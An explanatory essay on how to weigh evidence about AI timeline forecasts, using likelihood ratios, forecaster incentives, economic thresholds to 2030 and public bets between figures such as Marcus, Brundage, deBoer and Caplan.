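A hypothetical reader gives the five-year claim a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. The reader then sees evidence that is 1.5 times more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false, so the odds become 1.5 to 9 and the probability rises to 14%. If the evidence were ten times more likely, the odds would become 10 to 9 and the probability would rise to 53%. People are equally likely to voice pure hype whether or not the claim is true, so hearing it leaves the probability at 10%.

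Executives' confidence is weak evidence that AI is about to transform the economy. If 95% of them would sound confident when it was, and 80% when it wasn't, their confidence would be only about 1.2 times as likely in the first case. Record investment is not much stronger evidence. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast from July, Wiblin puts this year's capital spending on AI at perhaps $600 billion. Sarma and colleagues rate such investment among the most robust signals of what the industry believes, but a bubble would also produce it.

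New benchmark records do little to show which forecasts are right, because nearly everyone expects more of them. A result that one side had ruled out is much stronger evidence. The proof of a Millennium problem in 2026 was far more likely if AI was close to expert reasoning than if it could only repeat what it had read. That proof supports claims about AI's reasoning much more strongly than claims about its economic effects.

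Customers' spending is better evidence than investors' spending. Wiblin reckons that Anthropic probably charges more than twice what it costs to answer a prompt. He also reports that the rent for an Nvidia chip from 2022 had risen by 50% since December, although computing usually gets about 30% cheaper each year. This is strong evidence that AI is not a toy. It is weaker evidence on whether AI is transformative or only very useful, and Wiblin thinks the industry could become profitable without superintelligence. He also shows that a short trend can mislead badly, since Anthropic's revenue would equal the whole world's output in early 2028 if its recent growth continued.

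Three independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the reader's estimate from 10% to 27%. But confidence, investment and share prices tend to rise together in a boom, so someone who has already counted one of them should raise their estimate very little for the other two.

### Checks on a forecaster

People who can't judge the technical evidence can still look at how a forecaster works. A good forecast gives a probability and is specific enough to be checked later. The forecaster should also have a published record that includes the misses, and should explain each change of mind. It helps if they don't profit from the conclusion.

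*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) is a good example of most of this. The forecaster chose five subjects, from video games to mathematics, and for each named one task they thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with a 20% chance. If those probabilities are right, AI should do about five of the ten tasks. In August the forecaster published a provisional verdict on all ten, but AI models did much of the scoring, so someone else should check it.

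Cotra also gave reasons for a revised forecast. Her evidence included 19 software tasks that would each take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. A reader who thinks reliability matters most can revise by less based on the same figures.

### Who gains from the answer

AI company leaders benefit from predicting short timelines, which helps them raise money and recruit staff. But they also see systems months before the public does, so their forecasts are still informative. If this early access makes their forecasts much better, their predictions for the next few months should be more accurate than those of outsiders. Since 2023, their record on such predictions has been mixed.

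Commercial interest can affect the evidence as well as the predictions. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 to a public leaderboard that differed substantially from the version it released.

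Some incentives discourage bold claims about AI, however. Companies may prefer not to publish how much of their research AI does, because the figure could alarm regulators or help competitors. Sceptics have interests too. Marcus has written several books on the flaws of current AI, and an economist who has published a low estimate will find it awkward to publish a high one. They usually have less money at stake than a company selling shares, but concern for their reputations can influence them just as strongly.

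A statement is stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's interests, because the speaker is less likely to make it if it is false. Altman's admission about slow adoption is one example, and a concession from Marcus about AI's abilities would be another.

Sarma and colleagues propose that companies share internal records with regulators or independent evaluators, perhaps through a trusted consortium. The records would include productivity figures and logs of who or what changed the code. METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic in October was a step toward this.

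### Forecasts that change the outcome

AI forecasts, unlike eclipse forecasts, can affect what they predict, because they influence investors, job-seekers and governments. Sarma and colleagues compare them with Moore's law, which began as an observation about how fast chips were improving. The semiconductor industry then based its plans on it, and each company knew it would fall behind if it missed the pace. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

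If many people believe a forecast of AGI by 2031, investors could fund more data centres and more researchers could join the field, which could bring AGI closer. This helps only if the obstacle is a shortage of money or talent. If current methods can't produce systems that keep learning on the job, believing the forecast won't be enough to fix that.

A forecast can also turn out wrong because people acted on it. According to the notes to Wiblin's podcast, more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement calling for an international effort to develop ways to manage the speed of AI development. If warnings of AGI by 2030 persuade governments to slow development, and AGI arrives in 2036, the forecasters will score badly even though their warning may have been sound. They can avoid this by giving one probability that assumes governments intervene and another that assumes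 they don't. Observers would then score only the one whose assumption came true.

### What to watch before 2031

Sarma and colleagues suggest monitoring five things: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, the automation of AI research, measurable economic value, spending on computing power, and abilities that matter for national security. They also say people should reconsider long timelines if, for example, AI completes several-week software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

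They warn against treating such thresholds as "trip wires" for automatic responses, since AI has passed professional exams and many other milestones without any dramatic change in policy. Milestones also go out of date quickly. Early in 2026, their own list included FrontierMath as a test on which models were well below experts, and by September AI had nearly solved it.

AI may already have met the software threshold in a weak form. Cotra mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler. These jobs would take a person weeks or months, but the agents worked from very precise specifications and the results had flaws. Most forecasters now expect AI to complete longer software tasks, so the next doubling of the time horizon will hardly show which side is right. Results on month-long projects with no automatic check on success would be a better test.

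Whether AI has met the research threshold depends on what people count. Anthropic said this summer that Claude wrote 80% of its code and led about a quarter of its research. Wiblin points out that as AI takes over coding, coding becomes a smaller part of the staff's work. Sarma and colleagues add that automation may be needed just to keep progress at its current pace. An outside evaluator should therefore measure how fast AI is improving as well as how much of the work it does.

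The table gives possible thresholds. They are judgement calls, but if both sides agree on them now, neither can choose them later to suit the result.

| Observation | Date | If the five-year claim is on track | If AI spreads like earlier technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects outside software that AI completes alone, to the client's satisfaction | End of 2028 | At least half of a random sample | Less than a tenth |
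| AI's share of AI research, measured by outsiders | End of 2027 | Over 50%, with progress still speeding up | Perhaps over 50%, with progress no longer speeding up |
| US labour productivity growth | Any year to 2030 | Over 5% | 1% to 3% |
| Labour's share of US business output | End of 2030 | Below 47% | 51% to 54% |
| 10-year real interest rate, without an inflation or debt scare | End of 2029 | Over 5% | 1% to 4% |

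The latest productivity figures show why a forecast's threshold must be set carefully, because a single strong quarter can look like a boom in an ordinary year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that productivity grew at an annualised rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. Growth over the whole year was 2.4%, barely above the average of 2.2% since 1947. The first estimate for the year, in the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was slightly below that average.

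Labour's share of output was 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows a long decline from 66.2% in 1960. The share has fallen by an average of about 0.2 points a year since then, so new record lows are normal. *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the surprising productivity gains so far predate AI.

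Even if the economy is heading for rapid change, official statistics may not show it yet. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths to 2030. In all three, AI can affect 14% of work tasks in mid-2026 and people use it for a tenth of those, or 1.4% of all tasks. By 2030, the share of all tasks for which people use AI is 4%, 12% or 30%, depending on the path.

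| Result in 2030 | Modest change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with a world without AI | 1.6% higher | 32% higher |
| Effect on yearly GDP growth | Adds less than half a point | Growth reaches 15% |
| Unemployment | 0.1 points higher | Nearly one in five workers in cognitive jobs |

On the extreme path, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, by a broader measure than the official series above. Almost all the difference between the paths appears after 2027, so a calm job market in 2026 is about equally likely on each of them (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Korinek and colleagues work for or with Anthropic's research institute, but they attach no probabilities to the paths, and their model leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

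Slow growth in 2030 would count more against the claim about the economy than against the claim about thinking. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 14% chance that AI in 2030 could run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive. Even in that case, their median forecast was growth of about 3.5% a year, compared with 2.5% overall. They expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% to 59.1%.

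A positive result would also be more informative than a negative one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that productivity growth above 5% in 2029 has a 40% chance if the five-year claim is true and a 2% chance if it is false. Seeing that growth would multiply the odds that the claim is true by 20, while not seeing it would multiply them by only about 0.6, because the growth might still come in 2030 or 2031.

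### Public wagers

Bets force people to agree on terms. In December 2024, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, listed ten tasks. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without invented cases and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Three are much harder: Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries. Even if AI does the other seven, it must do at least one of these three for Brundage to win.

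If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to one that Brundage chooses. At those odds, Brundage should be at least 91% confident that he will win. But both men also promised to donate their amounts whoever wins, so the winner only decides where all $22,000 goes, and the odds are weaker evidence of their beliefs than they seem.

In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. At the end of 2025, jessicata thought AI could perhaps do the reading task, but fewer than four of the ten tasks overall. The bet is still open. Brundage could cite this autumn's proofs for the discovery task, though the judges would have to decide whether settling an old conjecture counts as "paradigm-shifting".

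The writer Freddie deBoer offered Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of AI 2027, a bet on the economy. He avoided terms such as AGI because they "let people move the goalposts endlessly", as quoted in Kling's *AI and the Economy*. According to Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, deBoer wins only if all his conditions hold in February 2029, including unemployment no higher than 18%. *zeshen's Shortform* quotes other conditions: GDP no more than 35% above its February 2026 level, productivity growth never above 8% in a year, and no official occupational category losing half its jobs.

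Traders on Manifold, a prediction market, gave deBoer a 61% chance of being right on every point. The other 39% isn't the chance of a transformation, because deBoer could lose without one. As zeshen notes, a small occupation could easily lose half its jobs. DeBoer could also win despite great change, since GDP could grow by 10% a year until the deadline and still be within his limit.

Economist Bryan Caplan and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, chose a much later date. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan explains that Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky therefore breaks even on average if he has a one-in-six chance of winning. Quadrupling output in 20 years requires growth of about 7% a year, while at 3% a year output would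 not even double. The bet covers both abundance and catastrophe, but it may still be unresolved in 2031 even if rapid growth has begun.

Bets on mathematics have moved fastest. According to AI Forecast Ledger, Eliezer Yudkowsky won his bet against the researcher Paul Christiano in 2025, when a Google system scored 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Tamay Besiroglu has bet the mathematician Daniel Litt that by 2030 AI will write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, for at most $100,000 each. Now that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved, the cost limit may be harder to meet than the quality standard.

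Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett had earlier offered a bet at even odds that AI progress would be slow. They would win if AI reached no more than one of a list of milestones, such as scoring 80% on every subject in the MMLU exam, by January 2026. By February 2025, traders in Manifold's market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave the pair an 8% chance of winning.
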